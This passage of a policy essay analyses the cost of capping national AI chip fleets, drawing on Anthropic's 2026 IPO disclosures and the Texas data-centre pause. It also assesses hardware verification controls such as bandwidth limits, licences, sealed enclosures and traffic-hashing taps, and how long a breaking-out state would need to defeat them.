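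A cluster limit is more useful than a token limit, because a state can't quickly lay thousands of kilometres of fibre. The limit would need to cover the links between sites as well as the sites themselves, and inspectors would need to check those links before a breakout, while the state still had a reason to let them in. Even then, it would delay only the part of the project that needs closely connected chips. If most of the forbidden work is inference, the number of chips and their memory still determine how fast a state can do it.

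## What would a cap cost while demand for inference is growing fast?

A limit on a state's total stock of chips is harder to evade than a limit on clusters or tokens, but it costs more because it removes capacity that customers would pay for. The amount it removes depends on how fast the stock would otherwise have grown.

| Yearly growth allowed | Fleet after three years (today = 1) | Compared with a fleet that doubles yearly | Compared with one that grows 2.6-fold a year |
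|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 13 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 2.0 | 24 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.4 | 42 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 8.0 | 100 per cent | 46 per cent |

If growth were limited to 25 per cent a year, the illustrative fleet of two million chips would reach about 3.9 million after three years, compared with 16 million if it doubled yearly and 35 million if it grew at the current worldwide rate. How much the smaller fleet would affect customers depends on demand.

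### How fast demand is growing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed figures in October and November 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. Some of these figures are more reliable than others.

| Figure for Anthropic | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year accounts, which auditors must check |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Quarterly accounts, unaudited |
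| Revenue run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion a year | The company's own measure |
| Share of compute spending that served paying customers, first half of 2026 | At most 27 per cent | Press calculation from the accounts |
| Spending commitments, November 2026 | $900.9 billion | Company statement to the regulator |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, based on the figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

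Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic calculates it by scaling 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions to a full year. It shows what the company would earn in a year if customers kept buying at the latest rate, which they may not do.

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than use because prices fell. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent in the quarter, or 5.3-fold in a year at the same rate. Growth across the industry may be slower, since Anthropic could be taking customers from competitors. But Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, so its sales may understate demand.

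Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368 per cent on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Costs grew more slowly partly because Anthropic had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knew how many customers it would have.

Investment plans assume that demand will keep growing. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030, going by the figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy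 (2026) put the 2026 data centre spending of America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 per cent of American GDP. They expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion. These figures are plans and commitments, and they would be just as large if the buyers had misjudged demand.

### What a cap would do to prices

When customers want more computing than the chips can supply, companies have to raise prices or ration the service, and both happened in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in April. Some business customers left for competitors, according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic relaxed the limits for some users after it rented more chips from SpaceX.

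In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on chips it rented at short notice. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts, and gave it as a main reason for an operating loss of $567 million. A binding cap would make this kind of shortage last, because a company could no longer escape it by waiting for new data centres to open.

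Better hardware would make up part of the shortfall, since a freeze on total arithmetic speed would still allow chips with better memory. The latest yearly growth rates (2.6-fold for arithmetic speed, 4.6-fold for capacity to run models on long tasks) imply that new chips have about 2.25 times as much of this capacity per unit of arithmetic speed as those already in use. If companies replaced a fifth of a frozen fleet with such chips in a year, its capacity would rise by 25 per cent.

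Better software could also let the same chips do more work. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5 and that it preserved its profit margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its own cost per task must therefore have fallen by roughly as much. One improvement of this size lets the same chips do 1.67 times as many tasks, and two let them do 2.8 times as many.

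Suppose that demand at today's prices grows 5.3-fold in a year and that companies use the same share of their chips for customers as before. If use is inversely proportional to price, so that doubling the price halves use, the new price is today's price multiplied by 5.3 and divided by the factor by which capacity grows.

| Growth of the fleet in a year | Price after a year with one such software improvement | Price after a year with two |
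|---|---|---|
| None | 156 per cent higher | 53 per cent higher |
| 25 per cent | 76 per cent higher | 6 per cent higher |
| 160 per cent (the current rate) | 30 per cent lower | 58 per cent lower |

Demand growth and the pace of software improvement are both uncertain, but neither affects the comparison between rows. After one year, the service would cost about 3.7 times as much under a freeze as it would without a cap, and about 2.5 times as much under a 25 per cent limit. If customers were more sensitive to price, so that doubling it reduced use by three quarters, these figures would fall to 1.9 and 1.6.

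If software improves quickly, customers might hardly notice a 25 per cent limit in its first year, because most of the cost would be price cuts they never received. That could make a cap easier to introduce, but it wouldn't reduce the loss.

Astral Codex Ten claims, without giving a source, that the price of a token falls by 98 per cent a year. At that rate, even a 3.7-fold price increase would undo only about four months of decline. This understates the cost of a cap, because customers move on to stronger models and longer tasks that use more tokens. The essay also guesses that Plan A's registration and inspection of chips would raise their price by "a few percent", which covers the cost of tracking chips but not the cost of having fewer of them.

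### Fewer chips for customers or for research

A company could protect its customers from a cap for a while by moving chips out of research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated that at most 27 per cent of this went to serving paying customers, up to about 7 per cent to serving free users, and at least 66 per cent to training, research and internal use.

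In the example with a freeze and two software improvements a year, Anthropic could keep its prices steady by giving paying customers about 41 per cent of its computing power after one year and 63 per cent after two. After three years, they would need 96 per cent, which would leave almost nothing for research. These figures assume that the gap grows at the same rate each year.

Anthropic's behaviour during the recent shortage suggests it would be reluctant to do this. By the same calculation, paying customers' share was at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025, so it fell while demand exceeded supply. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it allocates it. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that poor allocation decisions could leave it unable to train competitive models or to serve its customers properly,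 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

An industry-wide cap would make cutting research somewhat safer for a company, since its competitors would be short of chips too. But research produces the software improvements that let companies serve more customers with the same chips, so a company that stopped its research would have to raise prices sooner than the example suggests.

Anthropic's division of its chips may not be typical, because companies other than the leading AI developers own or rent most AI compute. But for the developers, a large part of a cap's cost could be slower research, which is much harder to value than lost sales. Customers would be affected years later, when better models arrived late, and people who think AI is advancing too fast would count the delay as a benefit.

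### What the lost capacity is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of an imaginary 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years, including construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue. They estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion, and that a three-month delay costs about $178 million. By comparison, a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Delay is expensive mainly because a site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new.

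The estimate is for a single owner whose competitors keep building. A cap would hold back every owner, so the price of computing would rise. In the same model, 5 per cent more revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to the value of a site. If smaller increases have proportional effects, a price rise of just over 3 per cent would fully compensate an owner for a year's delay. Data centre owners as a group could therefore lose much less than $550 million per delayed site, and might gain, but their customers would pay more for computing.

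The model also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. A company that spends $1 million on AI and saves $3 million would lose $2 million if it could no longer buy the service. Neighbours would be spared the noise and pollution of sites that never opened. The $550 million is therefore a poor guide to what a delay costs society, though it is a reasonable guide to how hard a developer would fight one. The paper describes its results as tentative because most of the relevant data is private.

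According to its accounts, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. This is an average over all its chips, so it doesn't measure the value of an extra chip, which might go to research and earn nothing for years. The short-notice rentals are better evidence of what extra capacity is worth, since Anthropic chose to buy $5.0 billion of it at a high price.

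The cost of a cap rises faster than the amount of capacity it removes, because customers give up their least valuable uses first. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a cap that removes twice as much compute costs about four times as much. A cap that kept the fleet a tenth smaller than it would have been would mostly end uses barely worth paying for. But after three years, a 25 per cent growth limit would leave the fleet nearly nine tenths smaller than it would have been at current growth, ending many uses that customers value highly.

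### Who would pay

Customers would pay higher prices or face stricter usage limits. Large businesses could afford the higher prices more easily than individuals and small firms. About 250 organisations already spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic.

A cap would benefit cloud companies that already have chips in place. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). They have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so SpaceX could soon demand a higher price if a cap made chips scarce.

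Companies with half-finished data centres would lose money, although how much of the loss they shared with their customers would depend on their contracts. Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their capacity, but Nscale, another supplier, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered. If a cap stopped deliveries, a supplier like Nscale could be left with a building that earned no rent.

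A cap could cost chip makers most of their sales. At the current rate of growth, the computing power they deliver in a year is 1.6 times the total that existed at the start of that year. If a fifth of the chips need replacing each year, a freeze would cut deliveries, relative to that total, to about an eighth of their current level. A 25 per cent growth limit would cut them to a little over a quarter.

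Lenders' losses would depend on what they had financed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a $34.5 billion loan for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will use. The lenders pay it out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and the supplier, Broadcom, guarantees part of the debt. If a cap halted deliveries, the lenders would stop lending, and the chips they had already financed would become more valuable. A bank that had lent for an unfinished building or a chip factory would have no such protection.

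Poorer countries would have trouble outbidding American companies for scarce capacity, and many richer ones also depend on foreign data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large concentration of AI chips in operation, and warn that foreign suppliers could divert limited capacity to other priorities. A cap would make that more likely. If it also froze each country's current share of computing power, these countries could not reduce their dependence by building their own data centres.

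An equal percentage limit would take more from the United States than from China, because the United States has more chips and larger building plans. The Carnegie paper estimates that the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025 and China had 14 per cent. China made at most 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States that year, so its stock of chips might grow too slowly for a moderate limit to affect it, unless it could import more.

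### Auctions, quotas and priority uses

A government with a fixed amount of computing power to distribute could sell it, give it to existing owners or reserve it for particular uses.

In an auction, permits would go to the companies that expected to earn the most from them. Under the Carnegie model, the right to build a 100-megawatt site could be worth up to about $10 billion, and more once scarcity raised prices. The government could use the money to compensate customers or to buy AI services for hospitals and schools. But the richest companies could buy permits to keep rivals out. Anthropic already tells investors that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources".

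A quota based on current holdings would be simpler to introduce than an auction, because no owner would have to pay for chips it already had. But it would give those owners the extra profits from scarcity and make it hard for new companies to enter. If owners could trade their quotas, the chips would end up with much the same users as after an auction, but the money would go to the original owners instead of the public.

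Giving priority to uses such as medicine or emergency services would protect people who need AI but can't outbid a bank for it. However, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, and companies would have a reason to describe ordinary work as essential. Texas has a cruder rule for electricity. A 2025 law requires utilities to cut off non-critical new large users, including data centres, when the grid runs short (POWER magazine, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). The rule depends mainly on who the customer is, so nobody has to examine individual computing jobs.

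A mixed system looks most workable, with a government setting aside a fixed share of compute for public services and auctioning the rest. Internationally, Plan A would promise a share of compute to middle powers that joined the agreement. The method of allocation affects who pays for a cap far more than it affects breakout time, because a government that broke the agreement could take the chips from whoever held them.

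### The pause in Texas

Texas tried a much milder limit on construction in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project waiting to join the state's main electricity grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that the order effectively stopped approvals until the audit was complete. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, to a grid whose record peak demand was only 91 gigawatts. Abbott acted out of concern about electricity, water and effects on local communities, not to limit AI.

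The pause had large gaps. It did not cover approved data centres already under construction, sites that generated all their own power, or parts of Texas outside the main grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026).

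The grid audit took longer. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of projects had answered the questions by 3 December and that the grid operator planned to finish by 10 December. Another pause may follow, since Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January.

A simple estimate of its cost would be far too high, because many of the projects in the queue exist only on paper. If every data centre in the queue were a 100-megawatt site and lost three months, the Carnegie figures would give a total loss of about $760 billion. But developers often apply to connect the same project in several places, and Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

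The more certain costs fell on developers who had paid to join the queue. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, or $5 million for a 100-megawatt site. Under the draft rules in force when the pause began, a developer who withdrew would get back only a fifth of the security left after paying the utility's costs. Investors may have feared broader restrictions. The Business Times attributes a sharp fall in AI shares in early November to expectations that politicians would regulate data centres more strictly.

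The Texas pause is a poor guide to how a cap would affect AI prices. It lasted only a few months in one state, and a typical American site takes about two years from approval to running its first chips, so customers would not yet have noticed the delay. It does show that when a government restricts one input, developers can generate their own power or build elsewhere. Neither response would get around a national cap on chips within the country, so a cap would be more effective than the pause and also more expensive.

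### Shortages that already limit growth

Electricity would limit the growth of data centres even without a cap. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, North American buyers wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five. The wait for large gas turbines is two to three years or more, and the manufacturer GE Vernova is sold out through 2028. Generating power on site can save a year or more compared with waiting for the grid, but it costs more and suits sites of a few hundred megawatts better than the largest ones.

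A cap removes no capacity if shortages, such as of memory or factory space for making chips, already hold growth below it. The tighter the shortages, the less capacity a given cap removes. If shortages slowed the fleet's growth to 50 per cent a year, a 25 per cent cap would leave 58 per cent of the capacity that would otherwise exist after three years, compared with 11 per cent at the current rate of growth.

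So far, however, such a limit would still prevent a lot of growth, because the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year despite shortages. A deterrence regime also can't rely on shortages in place of a cap, because companies are spending heavily to end them and they don't affect both rivals equally. According to the Carnegie paper, China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce.

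In the illustrative case, the safety margin lasts a decade only if the fleet grows by about 5 per cent a year. Governments could guard against a sudden surge at little cost by setting a cap just above the growth they expected, but that cap would be too loose to preserve the margin. A cap strict enough to preserve warning time would therefore be expensive, unless much worse shortages slowed growth anyway.

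Even an expensive cap could be worth its price if it made a rival's successful breakout sufficiently less likely. Suppose a cap cost the United States 1 per cent of GDP each year, or about $335 billion. If a successful breakout would do damage equal to ten years of GDP, the cap would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. If the damage were equal to only one year of GDP, the reduction would have to be a full percentage point. The cost and damage figures are invented for illustration.

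But the cap has to reduce the chance of a breakout, and a loose one would stop doing so while customers were still paying for it. In the illustrative case, a 25 per cent growth limit preserves the margin for 26 months. By then, the fleet would be about a fifth of the size it would have reached at the current rate of growth. After that, the limit would no longer give enough warning unless the governments tightened it or found a faster way to detect a breakout and respond.

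## Can hardware controls slow conversion without limiting scale?

A cap lengthens the part of breakout time that a state spends computing. Hardware controls could instead lengthen the time it takes to convert commercial data centres, which does not shrink as the fleet grows. In principle, such controls could therefore preserve warning time without limiting how many chips companies buy.

In the illustrative case, conversion takes 30 days, and a rival needs 120 days to detect a breakout and respond. If controls lengthened conversion to 120 days, a breakout would take longer than 120 days no matter how large the fleet became. The table shows the effect if the fleet keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

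| Months from the start | Breakout time with 30 days of conversion | Breakout time with 120 days of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 days | 265 days |
| 12 | 86 days | 176 days |
| 24 | 51 days | 141 days |
| 36 | 38 days | 128 days |

After three years the longer conversion leaves a margin of only eight days, so governments that doubted the 120-day figure would want more.

The floor also depends on how the control causes the delay. Suppose technicians have to free the chips one by one and need 120 days to finish the fleet. The state could start computing on the first day and add chips as they became available. With a million chips, the breakout would take about 205 days instead of 265. With ten million chips and ten times as many technicians, it would take 59 days, and the floor would be gone. To create a real floor, a control has to delay every chip, for instance by requiring parts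 that take four months to manufacture. If the state can stockpile those parts beforehand, the control adds very little delay.

### Limits on the links between chips

The simplest control limits how much data can pass between groups of chips, which works because training needs far more of this traffic than inference does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, requires each group of chips to exchange more than 100 billion bytes per second. A rack of 72 chips that serves text to customers needs about 1.4 million bytes per second.

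They tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent two to three gigabytes per second between the machines, while serving text sent about ten kilobytes per second. Of the permitted uses, image generation needed the most bandwidth, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second, so a limit of one megabyte per second would allow it. The same limit would catch a basic version of DiLoCo, which exchanged updates only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but each exchange still ran at 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

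A limit like this obstructs training across groups for as long as it stays in place. It doesn't prevent training within one group, and it may do little against reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the work would take a couple of person-weeks and no new hardware. But their version is software on the operator's own machines, which they call "trivially spoofable", and it involved only four chips, far fewer than a commercial data centre has.

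Rivals would need a separate device on the cables. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the vendor Lucid Computing, puts a traffic limiter at the edge of each group of chips, such as a rack of 72. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, provided inspectors had physical access to the data centre. The inspectors would not need to see any code.

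The idea grew out of a stricter one, called "fixed set", that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. Each chip would work closely with a small group of other chips, and the operator could not easily network it with any outside that group. If the restriction were part of the chip, rewiring the building would not remove it. The drawback is that an operator could no longer regroup chips when some failed or when a new model needed a larger group.

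A fixed set of this kind needs chips that can identify their partners and resist tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) finds that security features inside AI chips could offer the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but it also finds unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

### Licences, location checks and sealed enclosures

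A chip could also require a licence that expires, and would stop working if the issuer refused to renew it. This would shorten the rival's response to a breakout more than it would lengthen conversion, because the rival would no longer have to sabotage anything. With 30-day licences, the million chips in the illustrative case could do only about a fifth of the forbidden computation before they stopped.

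Licence terms would have to shrink as the fleet grew. A fleet of 4.8 million chips could finish the whole run within 30 days, and at the current rate of growth the state would have that many in about 20 months. It would take about five years for the fleet to grow large enough to finish the run within a one-day licence.

But the two governments would have to agree on who issues the licences. A government that licensed its own chips would keep renewing them. If renewal needed the rival's consent, the rival could withhold it during an unrelated dispute and shut down hospitals and banks. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. This guards against that abuse, but a cheating state could veto action against itself if it were one of those parties.

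Location checks don't prevent conversion, but they are much closer to use. A trusted server sends a request to a chip, the chip signs its response with a secret key, and the delay shows how far away the chip could be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September 2026 that such checks were also the cheapest way to locate chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

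Location checks would help inspectors notice chips that left a declared site, but they would not reveal a breakout that used the civilian fleet, because the chips would stay in place and only their workload would change.

Sealed enclosures could protect the other controls. An ordinary seal shows whether someone has opened the box. A stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip and can include an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An outside reviewer of the field found little progress by the summer of 2026.

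In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI doubts that any seal will be enough on its own. Cankaya considers full protection against a highly capable state unlikely in the near future, "if ever", and therefore assumes cameras, sensors or guards at every monitored site. If an enclosure is designed to destroy the chip when tampered with, a faulty sensor could ruin expensive hardware that nobody had touched.

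### Recording traffic and replaying samples

The most informative control records everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and lets inspectors check samples later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the recording device, and Cankaya's *System Overview* describes how the rest would work:

1. A device on the cable, called a network tap, copies the traffic and computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the data.
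2. The rival receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random, and the operator enters the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers repeat the claimed job and compare the result with the record.
5. Both sides see the verdict, but no customer data or model weights leave the building.

Neither government has to trust the other's chips. In Cankaya's design, the sealed room contains at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and nothing comes out unless their results match.

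Inspectors can catch large violations with small samples. If they check one job in a thousand and the operator runs 3,000 forbidden jobs, they have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. A busy data centre handles far more than 3,000 jobs in a day. Sampling keeps the cost down, and Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and that can be installed in weeks or months. These are goals for a draft design, and nobody has built the whole system.

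Parts of the system exist. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports bench tests of the hashing step on several kinds of processor, and the firm has also built prototype taps and bandwidth limiters. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, including whether splitters will work on the fastest links and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. The note recommends starting with a demonstration on a data centre that only runs inference.

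Recording traffic can reveal far more than limiting it, though it does not stop a forbidden job. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, the recordings could prove that an operator runs only approved models and does no unreported training. They could therefore expose a project that uses thousands of AI systems for forbidden research, which a limit on training would miss.

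### Plan A's list of approved models

Plan A combines several of these controls. Data centres that serve customers would run only inference code and models on an approved list. Operators would remove the fast network between racks, accept a limit on the slower one that carries customers' requests, and periodically wipe each rack's memory before reloading an approved model. Inspectors would record the traffic and replay samples.

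In July 2026 a self-described non-expert published detailed notes on this scheme, and a contributor to the plan replied. The reviewer aimed to slow forbidden training a thousandfold, reasoning that beyond that point the state's unmonitored chips would matter more. That slowdown would stretch the illustrative run from 145 days to almost 400 years.

A traffic limit alone might be far from enough. The reviewer considered a limit of ten megabytes per second for each rack. At that rate, sending one uncompressed update to a model with a trillion weights would take about a day. If the state compressed its updates and sent them rarely, as Covenant-72B's developers did, the slowdown might be only tenfold. The illustrative run would still take about four years, but the tenfold figure is extrapolated from a much smaller model trained on far fewer chips.

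Wiping the memory would make training harder, since a rack would lose any progress it had not yet sent elsewhere. In Amodo Design's first test, however, a provable wipe of one rack took about 24 hours, so wiping daily would leave no time for customers. On the reviewer's reading, the wipe also left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The contributor suggested keeping disks outside the racks, which might cut the time to 43 minutes, or 3 per cent of a rack's working time if done daily.

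Video is a problem for any tight limit on traffic. The reviewer asked how a limit meant for text could accommodate a service that produces video, and the contributor was also concerned about video input. AI systems that operate computers or control robots take in a lot of video, and a limit high enough for them might also let the operator send in changes to the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated short clips from written captions but did not test video input, so their results are only partly reassuring. Negotiators might have to confine video services to separate, more closely watched data centres.

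The two also discussed who has to trust the computers that replay the samples. If the rival trusts them, it can check exactly which code and model ran, but the operator has to worry that they will leak its secrets. According to an estimate cited in the notes, physical isolation could limit hidden leaks to thousands of bits per second for less than 1 per cent of a data centre's cost. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text describing a valuable training method would take less than a minute. The contributor agreed that this was an open problem.

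When only the operator trusts the replay computers, its secrets are safer, but the rival can't read the code. One proposed solution is to limit the data and computation behind each answer. Reproducing a step of a large training run would take roughly a million times as much of both as answering a customer. The reviewer found this promising but had not yet determined whether it works.

Replay also requires a job to produce exactly the same result twice, which AI software often fails to do. The company Thinking Machines reports that exact repetition slows its training by about 5 per cent, and DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown. An engineer who commented on Cankaya's draft doubted that operators could maintain exact repetition across a whole fleet, since one software update, or one component that behaves slightly differently, can change the result.

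Cryptography might eventually replace the trusted computers. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. In the reviewer's small experiments, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the computation. Even so, an operator that set aside a thousandth of its computing power could prove about one token in a billion, which the reviewer thought might be enough. The contributor replied that long conversations could increase the computation needed for a proof by several more powers of ten, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

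Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to supporters calling this kind of verification "trustless". The two governments would still have to trust each other's declarations, the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. Monitoring also doesn't give a state a reason to keep to an agreement, though it can show that the state has broken it.

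### After the inspectors have gone

Most of these designs assume that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Cankaya argues that monitoring deters such a state if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it expects to gain. A state attempting a breakout may expect to gain so much that it no longer cares about discovery. It already has the chips, so it can expel the inspectors and attack the controls openly. The controls then help only for as long as it takes to remove or defeat them.

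| Where the control is | What the state would have to overcome | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the operator's machines | Its own software | Hours or days |
| Devices on the cables | The devices and any missing network equipment | Days or weeks with spare parts, perhaps months without |
| Features inside the chip | The chip's security | Unknown, and possibly very short after secret preparation |
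| An enclosure that destroys the chip | The loss of the chip | The time needed to obtain new chips |

These delays are judgements, since none of the tests described above measured how long a state would need to return a monitored data centre to unrestricted use.

Labour alone would probably not delay a state for long. A million chips as fast as an H100 would fill about 14,000 racks if each rack held 72. If a crew needs two hours to rework a rack, 200 crews working around the clock would finish in about six days. Missing equipment could take much longer to replace, so an agreement that removed the fast network would also have to limit stocks of switches and cables. Otherwise the state could keep a complete replacement network in a warehouse.

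Security inside the chip is harder to judge. Cankaya points out that attackers can practise in secret on copies of the equipment. A state might spend years looking for a weakness and then need only a few days to exploit it, and the same attack might work on every chip of that design. Those years would not add to breakout time, because they would come before the state decided to divert anything.

If the state had to replace the chips, the delay would depend on its factories and suppliers. If the American government seized Google's new chips as Broadcom shipped them, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it could replace a million in about six or seven weeks, provided the new ones carried no controls. China makes far fewer chips and would need much longer. The same enclosure could therefore give the United States plenty of warning of a Chinese breakout but China much less warning of an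 American one.

A state would have to remove few of the hardware controls to begin some forbidden projects. A bandwidth limit that permits inference also permits thousands of AI systems to do research on the same racks, so the state could assign its existing models to the forbidden work almost immediately after inspectors left. Only a control that could stop the chips altogether, such as a licence that expires, would delay that kind of breakout, and only if the state couldn't bypass it.

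Hardware controls could therefore plausibly add 90 days to conversion only if the state had to manufacture or import something it could not stockpile in advance. No existing control has been shown to cause such a delay.

### Controls that fail visibly

A control that withstands open attack for only a few days could still be useful if removing it set off an alarm. If the rival learned within a day that the monitors were lost, detection and response in the illustrative case would take 61 days instead of 120, and the margin would grow from 55 days to 114.

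An alarm would also make a lasting floor on breakout time much easier to achieve. If detection took a day, conversion would need to take just over 61 days, rather than 120, to keep breakout time long enough regardless of fleet size.

Cankaya's design would produce this alarm without a special sensor, because the taps send hashes continuously and the hashes would stop if the state disabled the taps. To hide this, the state would have to make the taps produce false records that still matched when inspectors replayed them, which is much harder than cutting a cable.

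The rival would have to distinguish an attack from ordinary faults. If each of the 14,000 racks had one monitor and each monitor failed about once in five years, about eight would fail on a typical day. The chance of thirty or more independent failures in one day would be far below one in a million, so the rival could be confident that a rapid removal was under way soon after it began. If the state tried to hide the removals by only doubling the normal number of failures, it would need almost five years to remove the monitors from all the racks.

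But real failures aren't always independent. A power cut or a bad software update could disable thousands of monitors at once, and a state could describe an attack as an accident. An agreement could require operators to switch off any rack without a working monitor until inspectors had repaired the monitor. Cankaya also wants the two sides to learn in advance which false alarms are common and to agree on how to investigate them. Investigations would have to be quick, since one lasting 30 days would use up about half the time the alarm had saved.

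Even if an alarm proved that monitoring had stopped, the rival could not be sure of the state's intentions. A government might expel inspectors because it had caught one of them spying. The states could therefore make it a violation to run chips unmonitored for any purpose. The rival would then not have to prove that the state was training a forbidden model, but its leaders would still have to decide whether a broken monitor justified an attack.

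### Existing chips and new ones

Controls on new chips could keep breakout time above 120 days even without changes to existing chips. Suppose the state has a million unrestricted chips today, and every chip it buys from now on has a control that takes 120 days to overcome. It could start the forbidden run on the old chips after 30 days and add the new ones after 120. As the fleet grew, breakout time would fall from 175 days towards 120 but never below it, and the old chips would wear out in the meantime.

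But such controls aren't ready, and the stock of unrestricted chips is growing. If a new chip design took two years to reach the market, the state would by then have nearly seven times as many unrestricted chips, enough to complete the illustrative breakout in 51 days. A regime that started soon would therefore have to add controls to existing data centres.

Baker and colleagues find that some network taps and power sensors could be retrofitted to existing chips, while security inside the chip might require replacing it. The strongest taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that he wants companies to start building verification devices and kits that would restrict existing chips to inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that early research could lower the cost of verification and ease the security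 worries that might prevent an agreement.

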